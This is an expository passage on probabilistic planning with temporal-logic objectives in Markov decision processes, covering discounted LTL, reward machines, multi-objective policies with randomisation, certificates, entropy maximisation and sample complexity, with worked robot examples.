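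In the experiments, the planner handled products with up to 43,200 states, with about three minutes to find winning supports and another three to plan. Two tasks on a grid with traps show how far its results can fall below the optimum. In both, an agent has to avoid the traps and reach a goal, once in the easier task and infinitely often in the harder one. Any policy does at least as well on the easier task as on the harder one. Yet on the 50 × 50 grid, the planner reached 0.530 on the harder task and only 0.334 on the easier one. On the 120 × 120 grid, the figures were 0.058 and 0.000. The paper attributes the difference to the easier task's automaton, which has three states instead of two and so makes the product larger to search.

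## What changes when earlier satisfaction counts for more?

In ordinary LTL, a robot that reaches B after a million steps satisfies F b just as well as one that gets there at once. Discounted LTL gives each run a value between 0 and 1 that depends on when events occur. On a finite MDP, an optimal policy for discounted LTL always exists but may need infinite memory, whereas finite memory is always enough for ordinary LTL.

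### How late events lose weight

Unlike the original logic of Almagor and colleagues, which keeps the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, the version that Alur and colleagues use discounts every temporal operator, including X. An event i steps away has weight λⁱ for some discount factor λ < 1. Different operators in a formula may have different factors. Write ρᵢ for the part of a run ρ that starts at position i. Then

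- ⟦p, ρ⟧ is 1 if p holds in the first state of ρ, and 0 otherwise;
- ⟦¬φ, ρ⟧ = 1 − ⟦φ, ρ⟧;
- ⟦φ ∨ ψ, ρ⟧ is the larger of ⟦φ, ρ⟧ and ⟦ψ, ρ⟧, and ⟦φ ∧ ψ, ρ⟧ is the smaller;
- ⟦X_λ φ, ρ⟧ = λ · ⟦φ, ρ₁⟧;
- ⟦φ U_λ ψ, ρ⟧ is the supremum, over all i ≥ 0, of the smallest of the numbers λⁱ⟦ψ, ρᵢ⟧ and λʲ⟦φ, ρⱼ⟧ for j < i.

As before, F_λ φ stands for true U_λ φ and G_λ φ for ¬F_λ ¬φ. Setting every λ to 1 gives back ordinary LTL.

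The formula F_λ p is worth λⁿ if p first holds at position n, and 0 if p never holds. G_λ p is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at position n, and 1 if it never fails. So F_λ p is worth more the sooner p holds, and G_λ p is worth more the later p fails.

For F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p, a run's value is that of its best unbroken block of positions where p holds. A block that starts at position n and lasts m steps has value λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ). With both factors at 0.9, a run whose only block starts at position 0 and lasts ten steps has value 0.65, although it violates FG p. A run whose only block starts at position 10 and lasts forever satisfies FG p but has value 0.35.

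This logic never sums values within a run. A robot that visits A a hundred times gets no more from F_λ a than one that makes only the first of those visits, so the logic doesn't reintroduce the mismatch caused by giving a point for each visit.

### The robot in a hurry

Let λ = 0.9 and let the robot start at home. If it sets out for B at once, it arrives at position 1 with probability 0.8, so F_λ b is worth 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. Waiting one step first lowers this to 0.648, and each further wait costs another 10%. The Bellman equations now contain the discount factor:

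- x(home) = max{0.9 · x(home), 0.9 · (0.9 · x(A) + 0.1 · x(broken)), 0.9 · (0.8 · x(B) + 0.2 · x(broken))}
- x(A) = 0.9 · x(home)
- x(B) = 1
- x(broken) = 0.9 · x(broken)

Waiting gives 0.648 and going to B gives 0.72, so the tie that could keep the robot at home forever is gone. The equations also have only one solution, because every update shrinks the difference between two candidate solutions by at least 10%.

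For F_λ a ∧ F_λ b, the robot needs at least three steps to visit both places, and it survives both trips with probability 0.72. The best value is therefore 0.72 · 0.9³, or about 0.525.

### Why an optimal policy always exists

Discounting makes the value of a formula continuous. If two words agree on their first n letters, the formula's values on them differ by at most λmaxⁿ, where λmax is the largest discount factor in the formula.

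The proof is by induction on the formula. The case n = 0 holds because values lie between 0 and 1. For n ≥ 1, a proposition has the same value on both words. Negation preserves differences, and taking a maximum or minimum never increases the largest difference. For X_λ φ, the two words agree on n − 1 letters after the first, so the difference is at most λ · λmaxⁿ⁻¹, which is at most λmaxⁿ. In the formula for U_λ, the words still agree on n − i letters from a position i ≤ n, and the difference there is multiplied by λⁱ, so λmaxⁿ is again an upper bound. A term from a position i > n lies between 0 and λⁱ on both words, so its difference is at most λⁱ, which is also at most λmaxⁿ.

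The compactness argument for infinite models therefore applies here too, so every finite MDP has an optimal policy. As with ordinary LTL, randomising can't raise the best value, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

The continuity proof works only if every operator discounts, so it doesn't cover the mixed formula F ¬p ∧ G_η p, which had no optimal policy in the two-state model with states "in" and "out". If both operators discount with the same λ, the value of leaving after k steps is the smaller of λᵏ and 1 − λᵏ. For λ = 0.9, the best choice is k = 7, with value 0.478.

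*Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (Nakagawa and Hasuo, 2014) gives another mixed formula without an optimum, G_η F p, on a model where p can hold at most once. Postponing p raises the value towards 1, but postponing it forever gives 0. In the strict version, G_λ F_λ p, with λ = 0.9, the highest value is 0.522, reached when p holds at step 6.

### Why it may need infinite memory

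In the two-state model, the controller has to count to seven before leaving. With λ = 0.99 it has to count to 69, since the best count k is near the value where λᵏ = 1/2. The controller needs more memory as λ grows, but the amount is finite for each λ.

Alur and colleagues show that two different discount factors can make it infinite. Their MDP has three states. In s₀ the controller has no influence: at each step, chance either keeps the process there or moves it to s₁. In s₁, where p₁ holds, the controller can stay or move to s₂, where p₂ holds and the process remains forever. The formula is

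F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂, with λ₁ < λ₂

It asks for a long stretch in s₁ that starts early, and also for an early arrival in s₂. If the process spends k₀ steps in s₀ and k₁ steps in s₁, the first half of the formula is worth λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁) and the second half λ₂^(k₀+k₁). The run gets the smaller of the two. Staying longer in s₁ raises the first and lowers the second, so the best k₁ is one of the whole numbers next to the point γ where they are equal:

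γ = log(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀) / log(1/λ₂)

Since λ₂/λ₁ is greater than 1, γ grows without bound as k₀ grows. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.9 the numbers are:

| Steps in s₀ (k₀) | Balancing point γ | Best k₁ | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 13 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 28 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 55 | 0.001 |

A long time in s₀ lowers the value of the first half of the formula much more than that of the second, because 0.5^k₀ falls faster than 0.9^k₀. The second half's value is then higher than it needs to be, so the controller can let it fall by staying longer in s₁. For large k₀, each extra step in s₀ calls for about 5.6 extra steps in s₁.

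No finite-memory policy can do this, even with randomisation. Such a policy has finitely many memory states, so there is some memory state m in which it enters s₁ with positive probability for infinitely many values of k₀. The distribution of k₁ from m is the same for all of those k₀. To be optimal, the policy would have to put all the weight of this distribution on the best k₁ for each of them, which is impossible because the best k₁ tends to infinity as k₀ grows. The policy therefore has a positive probability of choosing a suboptimal k₁ for some k₀, which lowers its value because every k₀ has positive probability.

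When λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the ratio λ₂/λ₁ is 1, so γ no longer depends on k₀. When both are 0.9, γ is about 6.6. If λ₁ is larger than λ₂, γ shrinks towards 0 and the controller should eventually leave s₁ after a single step. Finite memory is enough in both cases.

### Cutting off the future

The table also suggests that the infinite memory adds little. After ten steps in s₀, even a perfect choice of k₁ yields only about 0.001.

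In general, suppose a controller follows an optimal policy for T steps and then does anything at all. By continuity it loses at most λmaxᵀ, so it is ε-optimal if

T ≥ log ε / log λmax

For ε = 0.01, this gives T = 44 when λmax = 0.9 and T = 459 when λmax = 0.99. Finite memory is enough for a policy that only has to act well for T steps, since there are finitely many histories of that length.

To compute such a policy, Alur and colleagues unroll the MDP for T steps and store the labels seen so far in the state. They score each sequence of labels by the value the formula would have if everything later were worth 0, and give that score as a reward at the last step. Working backwards from there gives the best policy for these rewards. Each score can be off by up to ε, so the policy's value is guaranteed only to be within 2ε of the optimum. With λmax = 0.9, T = 44 is enough to get the scores within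 0.01, but guaranteeing the same for the policy takes T = 51.

This proves that near-optimal policies are computable, but it isn't a practical method. Even our four-state robot could produce about 35 trillion different label sequences in 44 steps. A usable algorithm would have to merge histories whose differences no longer matter to the formula.

### Reward machines for a single discount factor

When all operators share one factor λ, such merging is possible without loss. Alur and colleagues translate the formula into a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the labels and emits a reward cₜ at each step t. On every word, the sum c₀ + λc₁ + λ²c₂ + … equals the value of the formula.

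The construction follows the structure of the formula and keeps all rewards between 0 and 1 − λ. A machine that outputs 1 − λ at every step has a total discounted reward of 1.

- For a proposition p, the machine looks at the first letter. If p holds there, it emits 1 − λ forever, and otherwise 0 forever.
- For ¬φ, it replaces every reward c in the machine for φ by 1 − λ − c.
- For X_λ φ, it emits 0 once and then starts the machine for φ.

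Disjunction is harder because the machine has to earn the larger of two totals without knowing in advance which one that will be. It runs the machines for both halves side by side. Let R₁ and R₂ be their total rewards after n letters. The new machine remembers the scaled difference

ζ = (R₁ − R₂) / λⁿ

Either machine can earn at most λⁿ more. If ζ ≥ 1, the second can never overtake the first, so the new machine drops the second and continues as the first. If ζ ≤ −1, it drops the first. Otherwise it keeps both, and when they emit r₁ and r₂, it updates ζ to (ζ + r₁ − r₂)/λ. The new machine's reward is the increase in the larger total, divided by λⁿ, which it computes from ζ, r₁ and r₂.

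Alur and colleagues work through p ∨ X_λ q with λ = 2/3, where the basic rewards are 0 and 1/3. Suppose p holds at the first position and q at the second. The first letter earns 1/3 for p and nothing for X_λ q, so ζ becomes (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. After that, both machines earn 1/3 at every step. The gap between the totals stays the same, but the amount still to be earned shrinks, so ζ grows to 3/4 and then to 9/8. At 9/8, the total for p is certain to stay higher. Over all possible words, ζ takes only seven values: −5/4, −1/2, 0, 1/2, 3/4, 9/8 and 5/4.

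It isn't obvious that ζ, a real number, should always take finitely many values. The proof uses a property that every machine in the construction has. Within each strongly connected component, all transitions emit the same reward, either 0 or 1 − λ. A machine that leaves a component never returns, so it changes component only finitely often. While both machines stay in their current components, there are two cases:

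- If they emit the same reward, ζ is divided by λ at each step. It either stays at 0 or soon leaves the interval from −1 to 1.
- If the first emits 1 − λ and the second 0, then ζ + 1 is divided by λ at each step. Since ζ starts above −1, it soon reaches 1. The opposite case is symmetric.

So ζ can take only finitely many values before the machines change component or one of them drops out.

The machine for F_λ φ treats the formula as an infinite disjunction, φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ X_λ φ ∨ …. At each step it starts a new copy of the machine for φ and discards copies that can no longer attain the highest value. A copy started at step n can reach a value of at most λⁿ, so once an existing copy has reached that value, the machine need not start any more. The machine for U_λ similarly tracks a maximum of minima. These machines can be larger than necessary. For F_λ p with λ = 2/3, the general construction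 produces six states, although two are enough: one that emits nothing until p holds, and one that emits 1 − λ from then on.

Running the reward machine in step with the MDP gives a product with an ordinary discounted reward. If the machine is in state q and reads the label of s, it emits r(q, L(s)) and moves to some state q′. The optimal values satisfy

V(s, q) = r(q, L(s)) + λ · max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′, q′)

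Like the robot's equations, these have exactly one solution. Any policy that picks a maximising action in every product state is therefore optimal, however it breaks ties. Policy iteration or linear programming can find such a policy. Its memory is the state of the reward machine, so every formula with a single discount factor has an optimal finite-memory policy on every finite MDP. The machine may have to be large when λ is close to 1. In the two-state model with λ = 0.99, it needs at least 69 states just to time the departure.

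The construction fails with two discount factors because the reward still available from each half of a disjunction then shrinks at a different rate. After n letters, at most λ₁ⁿ is available from one half and λ₂ⁿ from the other, and the ratio between these bounds keeps changing as n grows. The same ratio makes γ grow in the three-state example. No reward machine can reproduce the values of that example's formula, since such a machine would yield a finite-memory optimal policy, and none exists.

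### Several discount factors

In 2023, Alur and colleagues listed exact synthesis with several discount factors as an open problem, and it may still be open. An algorithm for it couldn't always return a finite-memory policy, but it might still compute the optimal value or compare that value with a threshold t.

An algorithm can compute J* to any precision by cutting off later and later. If J* differs from t, the algorithm eventually determines which is larger, and this answers the threshold question. If J* = t, it would keep refining its estimate forever without answering the question.

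Exact ties are known to cause trouble with discounting. Bertrand and colleagues describe this trouble in computing the probability that the discounted sum of a random sequence of rewards exceeds t. Cutting the sequence off gives lower and upper bounds, but as the cutoff moves later, the gap between them tends to the probability that the sum is exactly t, which may be positive. They close the gap by computing that probability separately. As of September 2026, it was still unknown whether an algorithm can decide if some sequence over given digits has a given discounted sum, even with one discount factor. This doesn't show that synthesis for discounted LTL is hard, because discounted LTL takes maxima and minima rather than sums. Comparing two discounted-sum automata raises similar problems. Boker and Hefetz (2023) report in *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount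 Factors* that earlier work could decide the comparison only when both automata have the same integral discount factor.

In *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs*, Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak (2013) studied controllers that must achieve given expected values for several discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. They proved that this problem is decidable and that it is enough to use policies that become memoryless after some number of steps. Roughly, the reward with the largest factor eventually outweighs the others. The three-state example does not simplify this way, because the minimum compares both halves of the formula on every run, however many steps have passed.

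Even without probabilities, exact questions can be much harder than approximate ones. Almagor and colleagues showed that, under exponential discounting, checking whether a formula's value reaches a threshold on every path of a system takes polynomial memory, as for ordinary LTL. The problem becomes undecidable if formulas can also average two values. Nakagawa and Hasuo nevertheless gave an algorithm that finds a path whose value is within any chosen ε of the best, even when formulas include averages.

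### Is it still the same task?

Discounting gives the controller a reason to hurry, and a reason to keep trying after some failures. For example, the office agent that should reach A and never touch B can be given the objective F_λ A ∧ G_λ ¬B. With λ = 0.9, touching B at step 10 caps the value at 0.65 instead of making it 0, so the agent should still get to A quickly. But it has no reason to avoid touching B again, because only the first violation counts.

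Small changes in the transition probabilities also have only small effects on the value, which matters when those probabilities are unknown. A fixed deadline would achieve that too, but in a logic of finite words, GF p and FG p would then both mean only that p holds at the last step, as Alur and colleagues point out. Discounting distinguishes them. For a robot that shuttles reliably between home and A, G_λ F_λ home has value 0.91 and F_λ G_λ home only 0.1.

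The drawback is that the value is no longer a probability of success, and maximising it can lower that probability. Suppose the robot could also take a detour that always reaches B, in four steps. Under ordinary LTL the detour is optimal, because it succeeds with probability 1 instead of 0.8. With λ = 0.9, the detour has value 0.656 and the risky trip 0.72, so the optimal policy is to take the risky trip. The detour is optimal only if λ is above about 0.93.

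Late failures may not lower the discounted value. Consider the robot's third task in the form F_λ a ∧ F_λ b ∧ G_λ F_λ home, again with λ = 0.9. A perfect run is worth 0.729, because the second visit can't happen before step 3. If the robot leaves home for good at step 13 or later, the last part of the formula is still worth at least 0.746, so the minimum over the three parts doesn't change. One optimal policy is to visit both places, wait at home until step 12, and then travel until the robot breaks down. It attains the best discounted value, about 0.525, but satisfies the original formula with probability 0. The same thing happens for every λ below 1, although the robot may have to wait longer before leaving.

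Moving λ towards 1 doesn't always recover the original optimal value either. It does for F_λ b, since 0.8λ tends to 0.8. But G p ∧ F ¬p is a contradiction, so its value is 0. In the two-state model, its discounted version has value 0.478 for λ = 0.9 and almost 0.5 for λ = 0.99, because the controller always has time to satisfy each conjunct about halfway. Attaching a λ to each operator of an LTL formula therefore doesn't guarantee convergence to the ordinary value, but other forms of discounting can. Gimbert and Zielonka describe how MDPs with parity objectives, and so with any ω-regular objective after the product construction, are limits of discounted MDPs with several discount factors.

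## What if a policy must meet several requirements at once?

So far the controller has had a single number to maximise. Suppose instead that the robot must satisfy F b with probability at least 0.76 and, subject to that, should make F a as likely as possible. The order of its trips now matters, although it didn't for F a ∧ F b. Going to A first and then to B satisfies F a with probability 0.9 and F b with probability 0.72. The reverse order satisfies F a with probability 0.72 and F b with probability 0.8.

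A deterministic policy can meet the bound only by going to B first, because going to A first limits the probability of F b to 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. It then satisfies F a with probability at most 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin to choose its first destination and visits the other place afterwards, each probability is the average of its values for the two orders. This gives 0.76 for F b, which just meets the bound, and 0.81 for F a.

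Randomising never raises the optimal value of a single formula, but it can help when a policy must meet two requirements. Tossing a fair coin to choose between policies with values (0.9, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.8) gives their average, (0.81, 0.76), and neither policy alone is at least as good as this on both requirements.

```
P(F b)
0.80 |    *  B first
0.78 |             .
0.76 |                      o  fair coin
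0.74 |                               .
0.72 |                                        *  A first
     +------------------------------------------
     0.70      0.75      0.80      0.85      0.90   P(F a)
```

Coins with different biases give the other points on the segment, and no policy gets above it. To see this, suppose the robot earns 4 points for visiting A and 9 for visiting B. The highest possible expected total is 10.08, which both orders attain, so every policy satisfies

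4 · P(F a) + 9 · P(F b) ≤ 10.08

If P(F b) is at least 0.76, then P(F a) is at most (10.08 − 6.84)/4 = 0.81, so the fair coin is optimal. The segment is the Pareto curve of the two formulas, the set of achievable pairs in which neither probability can rise without the other falling.

An optimal policy exists here only because the bound is "at least 0.76". If the probability of F b had to be strictly above 0.76, the coin would have to favour B slightly. Policies could then get arbitrarily close to 0.81, but none would reach it.

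### A linear program that counts visits

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) showed how to compute such policies for any number of ω-regular objectives. The method forms the product of the MDP with automata for all the formulas. For every set R of formulas, it then finds the product states from which some policy satisfies all of R with probability 1. In each of these states, it adds a "stop" action that leads to a target for R and represents switching to that policy for good. For example, if trips never fail, the robot can satisfy either GF a or FG home with probability 1, but no run satisfies both, so it gets a stop action for each formula but none for the pair.

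This leaves a problem with several targets, which a linear program can solve. Its variables are expected visit counts: y(s, a) is the expected number of times the controller takes action a in state s. The process must leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry into s₀:

Σₐ y(s, a) = [s = s₀] + Σ P(s′, a′, s) · y(s′, a′)

Here [s = s₀] is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others, and the second sum is over all states s′ and actions a′. The probability of reaching a target is the expected number of entries into it. This is a linear function of the counts, so each bound on a probability adds one linear constraint.

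For the robot, it is enough to count useful trips:

| Count | Trips | Limit | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | to A, with nothing visited yet | u + v ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
| v | to B, with nothing visited yet | u + v ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
| u′ | to A, after visiting only B | u′ ≤ 0.8v | 0.4 |
| v′ | to B, after visiting only A | v′ ≤ 0.9u | 0.45 |

The program maximises P(F a) = 0.9(u + u′) subject to P(F b) = 0.8(v + v′) ≥ 0.76. Dividing each count by the total for its state turns the solution into a policy. Before it has visited anything, the robot goes to A with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. After visiting A, it goes to B with probability 1.

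Without discounting, some counts can be infinite. A robot that waits at home forever takes the action "wait" infinitely often. Etessami and colleagues first remove the states that can't reach any target. Then, if a policy gets to a point after which it would never reach a target, they replace the rest of the policy with one that has a chance of reaching one. This doesn't lower any of the probabilities, and for memoryless policies it makes every count finite.

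The linear program covers only memoryless policies on the extended product, so we still need to show that policies with memory can't do better there. The combinations of probabilities that memoryless policies can guarantee form a convex set, because the solutions of a linear program do. Suppose a policy with memory achieved a combination outside this set. Then, for some non-negative weights on the formulas, its weighted sum of probabilities would be higher than that of any memoryless policy. But a weighted sum of probabilities is a single expected reward, and some memoryless deterministic policy maximises it, which is a contradiction.

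On the original MDP, the resulting policy needs only finite memory, to track the states of the automata and whether it has stopped. Etessami and colleagues give an example where a policy needs both memory and randomisation just to satisfy two formulas with positive probability. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and, for LTL, doubly exponential in the size of the query, as it is for one formula.

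Computing the whole Pareto curve is harder. Even for two reachability objectives, the curve of an MDP with n states can have n^Ω(log n) corners, which grows faster than any polynomial. However, an approximation can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε. It is a set of achievable points such that, for every achievable vector r, some point t in the set satisfies r ≤ (1 + ε)t.

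The method also handles other combinations of bounds, which Etessami and colleagues wanted for verifying large systems part by part. Suppose one component feeds its output into another. A claim about the second component might be "if the input satisfies φ with probability at least 0.9, the output satisfies ψ with probability at least 0.8". This claim holds unless some policy for the input makes the probability of φ at least 0.9 and the probability of ψ less than 0.8, so checking it involves two objectives.

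### Switching when one task is done

The robot's optimal policy randomises until it has completed one task and then pursues only the other. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, prove that policies of this form are always enough for one objective and one constraint in co-safe LTL. In this fragment, a finite prefix is enough to show that a formula holds, and nothing later can change that, so the controller can ignore the formula from then on.

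In their example, chance picks one of two start states with equal probability. From the first, the controller can go to the objective's target, which ends the task, or try for the constraint's target. Each try succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. After a success, the controller returns to that start state. It should keep trying until it succeeds and then go to the objective's target, which satisfies both formulas with probability 1. From the second start state, it must commit to one target. If the constraint has to hold with probability 0.9 overall, the controller should choose the constraint's target there with probability 0.8. The objective then holds with probability 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. Deterministic policies and policies that depend only on the current state and time do worse.

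The theorem of Etessami and colleagues already implied that randomisation and finite memory are enough for this problem. The switching form also makes the computation smaller. What to do after the switch is an ordinary reachability problem, which one can solve in advance, so the linear program only has to cover the time before it. For the robot, that leaves two counts instead of four:

- P(F a) = 0.9u + 0.8v · 0.9
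- P(F b) = 0.8v + 0.9u · 0.8

Xuan and Wang note that the switching form doesn't extend directly to all of LTL. For example, no finite prefix can show that GF a holds, so there is no moment at which to switch.

### Recurring tasks and one coin toss

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study controllers that should maximize the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting another set infinitely often with at least a given probability. They call this constrained recurrence. If the target and the bad states can't be left once entered, it includes reaching the target while avoiding the bad states, because staying safe forever then means visiting safe states infinitely often.

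In one example, the controller can stay where it is or take a gamble, which leads to the target or to a bad state with probability 1/2 each. It must avoid the bad state with probability at least 0.9, so the best policy for reaching the target takes the gamble with a total probability of 0.2. No memoryless policy can do this, because a policy with any fixed chance of gambling at each step eventually gambles with probability 1. The controller has to choose at random once, and remember the result.

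A mixture policy does this by picking one of several policies at random at the start and following it for the whole run. In the example, it picks "always stay" with probability 0.8 and "gamble" with probability 0.2. The table shows which kinds of policy are enough when there is one constraint:

| Problem | Memoryless, deterministic | Memoryless, randomised | Mixture of memoryless deterministic policies |
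|---|---|---|---|
| discounted reward | no | yes | yes |
| reach final targets | no | yes | yes |
| long-run average reward | no | no | yes |
| reach a final target, avoid bad states | no | no | yes |
| constrained recurrence | no | no | only with an extra bit |

The last row differs because of tasks like GF a and GF b, for which a deterministic policy needs one bit of memory to alternate between A and B. Without that bit, it visits at most one of the two places infinitely often, so in any mixture of memoryless deterministic policies, the probabilities of satisfying GF a and GF b add up to at most 1. A mixture of two memoryless randomised policies is still enough.

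Two policies suffice because the achievable pairs of probabilities form a polygon. With one constraint, the optimum lies on an edge of the polygon, and one coin toss can choose between the policies at the edge's two ends. By the same reasoning, a mixture of at most k deterministic finite-memory policies suffices for k formulas.

Wagner and colleagues also study how many samples an algorithm needs if it doesn't know the transition probabilities but can sample any action in any state. To come within ε of both the constraint and the optimum, it needs roughly 1/p + B/ε² samples for each state and action, where p is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside maximal end components and B bounds the expected time until a run settles into the states it will keep visiting. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can use fewer in the worst case.

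The term 1/p is necessary even without a constraint. In one example, one action is worth 1/2, and repeating another is worth 1 if a certain rare transition exists. Otherwise, the first action is optimal. If the transition has probability p, an algorithm needs about 1/p samples before it can expect to see the transition. B/ε² samples are enough when the objective is to reach a final target, because missing a very rare transition then makes little difference.

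### Checking the answer

In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) give certificates for ω-regular objectives, either one or several at once. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues don't cover these objectives.

The software proves that some policy meets all the bounds by supplying the visit counts. For the robot, anyone can check that the counts 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45 stay within the limits and give probabilities of 0.81 and 0.76.

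To prove that no policy meets the bounds, it supplies a weight for each formula and a bound for each state. Suppose a designer asks for 0.85 for F a and 0.76 for F b. With weights 4 and 9, this would require an expected total of at least 10.24. The following bounds on the points still to be earned show that this is impossible:

- 10.08 with nothing visited;
- 7.2 with only A visited;
- 3.6 with only B visited.

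If the robot goes to A first, for example, it can expect at most 0.9 · (4 + 7.2) = 10.08. Going to B first also gives at most 0.8 · (9 + 3.6) = 10.08.

A certificate must also prove that the software found the right end components. It gives each state two numbers to prove that every state in a component can reach a chosen state and be reached from it. To prove that the components are maximal, the certificate ranks them so that every action that may leave a component has some chance of leading to one of lower rank. A union of several components then can't be an end component, because any action that leaves its lowest-ranked component has some chance of leaving the union.

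A certificate's size is linear in the size of the product MDP but exponential in the number of formulas. When the answer is "no", the certificate may have to prove that no end component satisfies certain formulas together. Deciding whether such a component exists is NP-complete for Rabin conditions, so short proofs that none exists are unlikely in general. A checker can also verify the product state by state, but not the translation of the formulas into automata.

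### Adding a reward to the formula

When a policy must satisfy a formula and also maximize a reward, there may be no finite-memory optimal policy. Suppose a controller receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays where it is, but must infinitely often make a two-step detour that gives no reward. The aim is to maximize the long-run average reward. If the controller stays for k steps between detours, the average is k/(k + 2), which is 0.83 for k = 10 and 0.98 for k = 100.

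Every finite-memory policy that meets the requirement averages less than 1, because it forms a finite Markov chain with the MDP, and in such a chain anything that happens infinitely often takes up a positive share of the time. A policy with infinite memory can stay for n steps before the nth detour, so its average after n rounds is (n + 1)/(n + 5), which tends to 1. An optimal policy therefore exists but needs infinite memory, although a memoryless policy would be optimal for either the detours or the reward alone.

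The designer probably did not intend this optimal policy. If the detour is a safety inspection, the inspections become rarer and rarer.

Ding and colleagues avoid this by minimizing the average cost per cycle, where a cycle is the time between visits to a chosen place. If every step costs 1 and each detour ends a cycle, a cycle with k rewarded steps costs k + 2, so putting off the detour raises the average. This only discourages delay in visiting the place that ends the cycle. If the formula also requires infinitely many visits to another place, the controller may still lower its average by going there less and less often.

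Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, instead look for a memoryless policy within ε of the optimum. They maximise efficiency, the long-run ratio of reward to cost, over policies that visit a set of target states infinitely often with probability 1. The average per cycle is essentially a special case of this ratio, in which only visits to the chosen place count as a cost. Efficiency satisfies both conditions of Gimbert's theorem, so some memoryless deterministic policy would be optimal if the visits were not required.

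Chen and colleagues compute this policy and then modify it so that, at each step, the controller has a small probability δ of following another policy that keeps visiting every state. In the detour example, if the controller starts the detour with probability δ whenever it can, it averages (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), so δ = 0.005 is enough for an average of 0.99. If the MDP has several maximal end components with target states, the method first determines which of them the controller should settle in.

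They give a formula for a δ that keeps the loss below ε, but they don't try to make the visits as frequent as possible within that limit. Their case study doesn't test the disturbance. In it, a robot delivers items on a 9 × 9 grid and earns its reward at the target states, so the most efficient policy already visits them infinitely often.

### Being hard to predict

The operator of a patrol robot may want its route to be hard to guess. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) looks for a policy with the highest entropy among those that satisfy an LTL formula with at least a given probability. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. If the possible runs have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

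Choosing uniformly at every junction isn't always best. Suppose one road leads straight to the goal and another forks into two later. The best policy takes the forking road with probability 2/3 and then each branch with probability 1/2, which makes all three routes equally likely.

Sometimes no memoryless policy is optimal. Suppose a controller can stay or leave for good, and it has to leave eventually with probability 1. If it leaves with probability δ at each step, the entropy is

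((1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)) + δ log₂(1/δ)) / δ

The entropy is 2 bits for δ = 0.5, 4.7 for δ = 0.1 and 8.1 for δ = 0.01, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 0. But at δ = 0 the controller never leaves, so the entropy is 0. Other finite-memory policies also have finite entropy, because the probability that they leave later than step n falls exponentially with n. A policy with a clock can reach infinite entropy by leaving at step n with probability proportional to 1/(n (log n)²) for n ≥ 2.

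Savas and colleagues show that, without a constraint, some memoryless policy always attains the maximum entropy if it is finite. An LTL constraint requires the product MDP, where they find the policy by solving a convex program over expected visit counts. When the entropy is unbounded, they cap the controller's expected time. In one grid world, a robot needs about 14 steps on average to complete its task with probability 1. With a cap of 14 steps, it follows only the shortest paths, while a cap of 60 lets it spread its routes over much more of the grid.

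## What if the transition probabilities are unknown or uncertain?

Every method so far assumes the transition probabilities are known. In practice, engineers estimate them from data, and for some formulas a tiny error can make the resulting policy useless.

Suppose a robot recharges every night at one of two stations, left or right. One station is safe, and the other starts a fire with probability δ each night it is used. The task is G ¬fire. Always using the safe station has value 1, while always using the other has value 0 for any δ > 0, because the probability of n nights without a fire is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which tends to 0. Swapping the two stations changes each transition probability by at most δ, but the policy that was optimal before the swap now has value 0. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*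 to show that a policy computed from an almost perfect estimate of the transition probabilities can be as bad as possible.

A deadline removes the problem. Over 30 nights, the probability of a fire is at most 30δ, so if δ is one in a million, the choice of station hardly matters.

The value jumps because a transition that was impossible becomes possible. If the same transitions stay possible, values vary continuously, since the probability that a memoryless policy reaches a target is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. But a small change in those probabilities can still change the value a lot. Suppose a robot keeps trying a door that opens with probability q on each attempt, jams for good with probability r, and otherwise stays shut. The robot gets through with probability q/(q + r), which is 1/2 when q and r are both one in a million and rises to 2/3 if q becomes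 two in a million.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. It learns by trying actions, often in a simulator that it can restart. The standard guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC). An algorithm is PAC for a formula if, for all ε > 0 and η > 0, it returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − η after N samples, where N depends only on ε, η, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. N can't depend on the transition probabilities because they are unknown.

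Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula has a sample-efficient PAC algorithm (N grows only polynomially) exactly when the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H letters of any word determine whether the word satisfies the formula. For example, a ∧ X a is finitary, but F a and G a are not.

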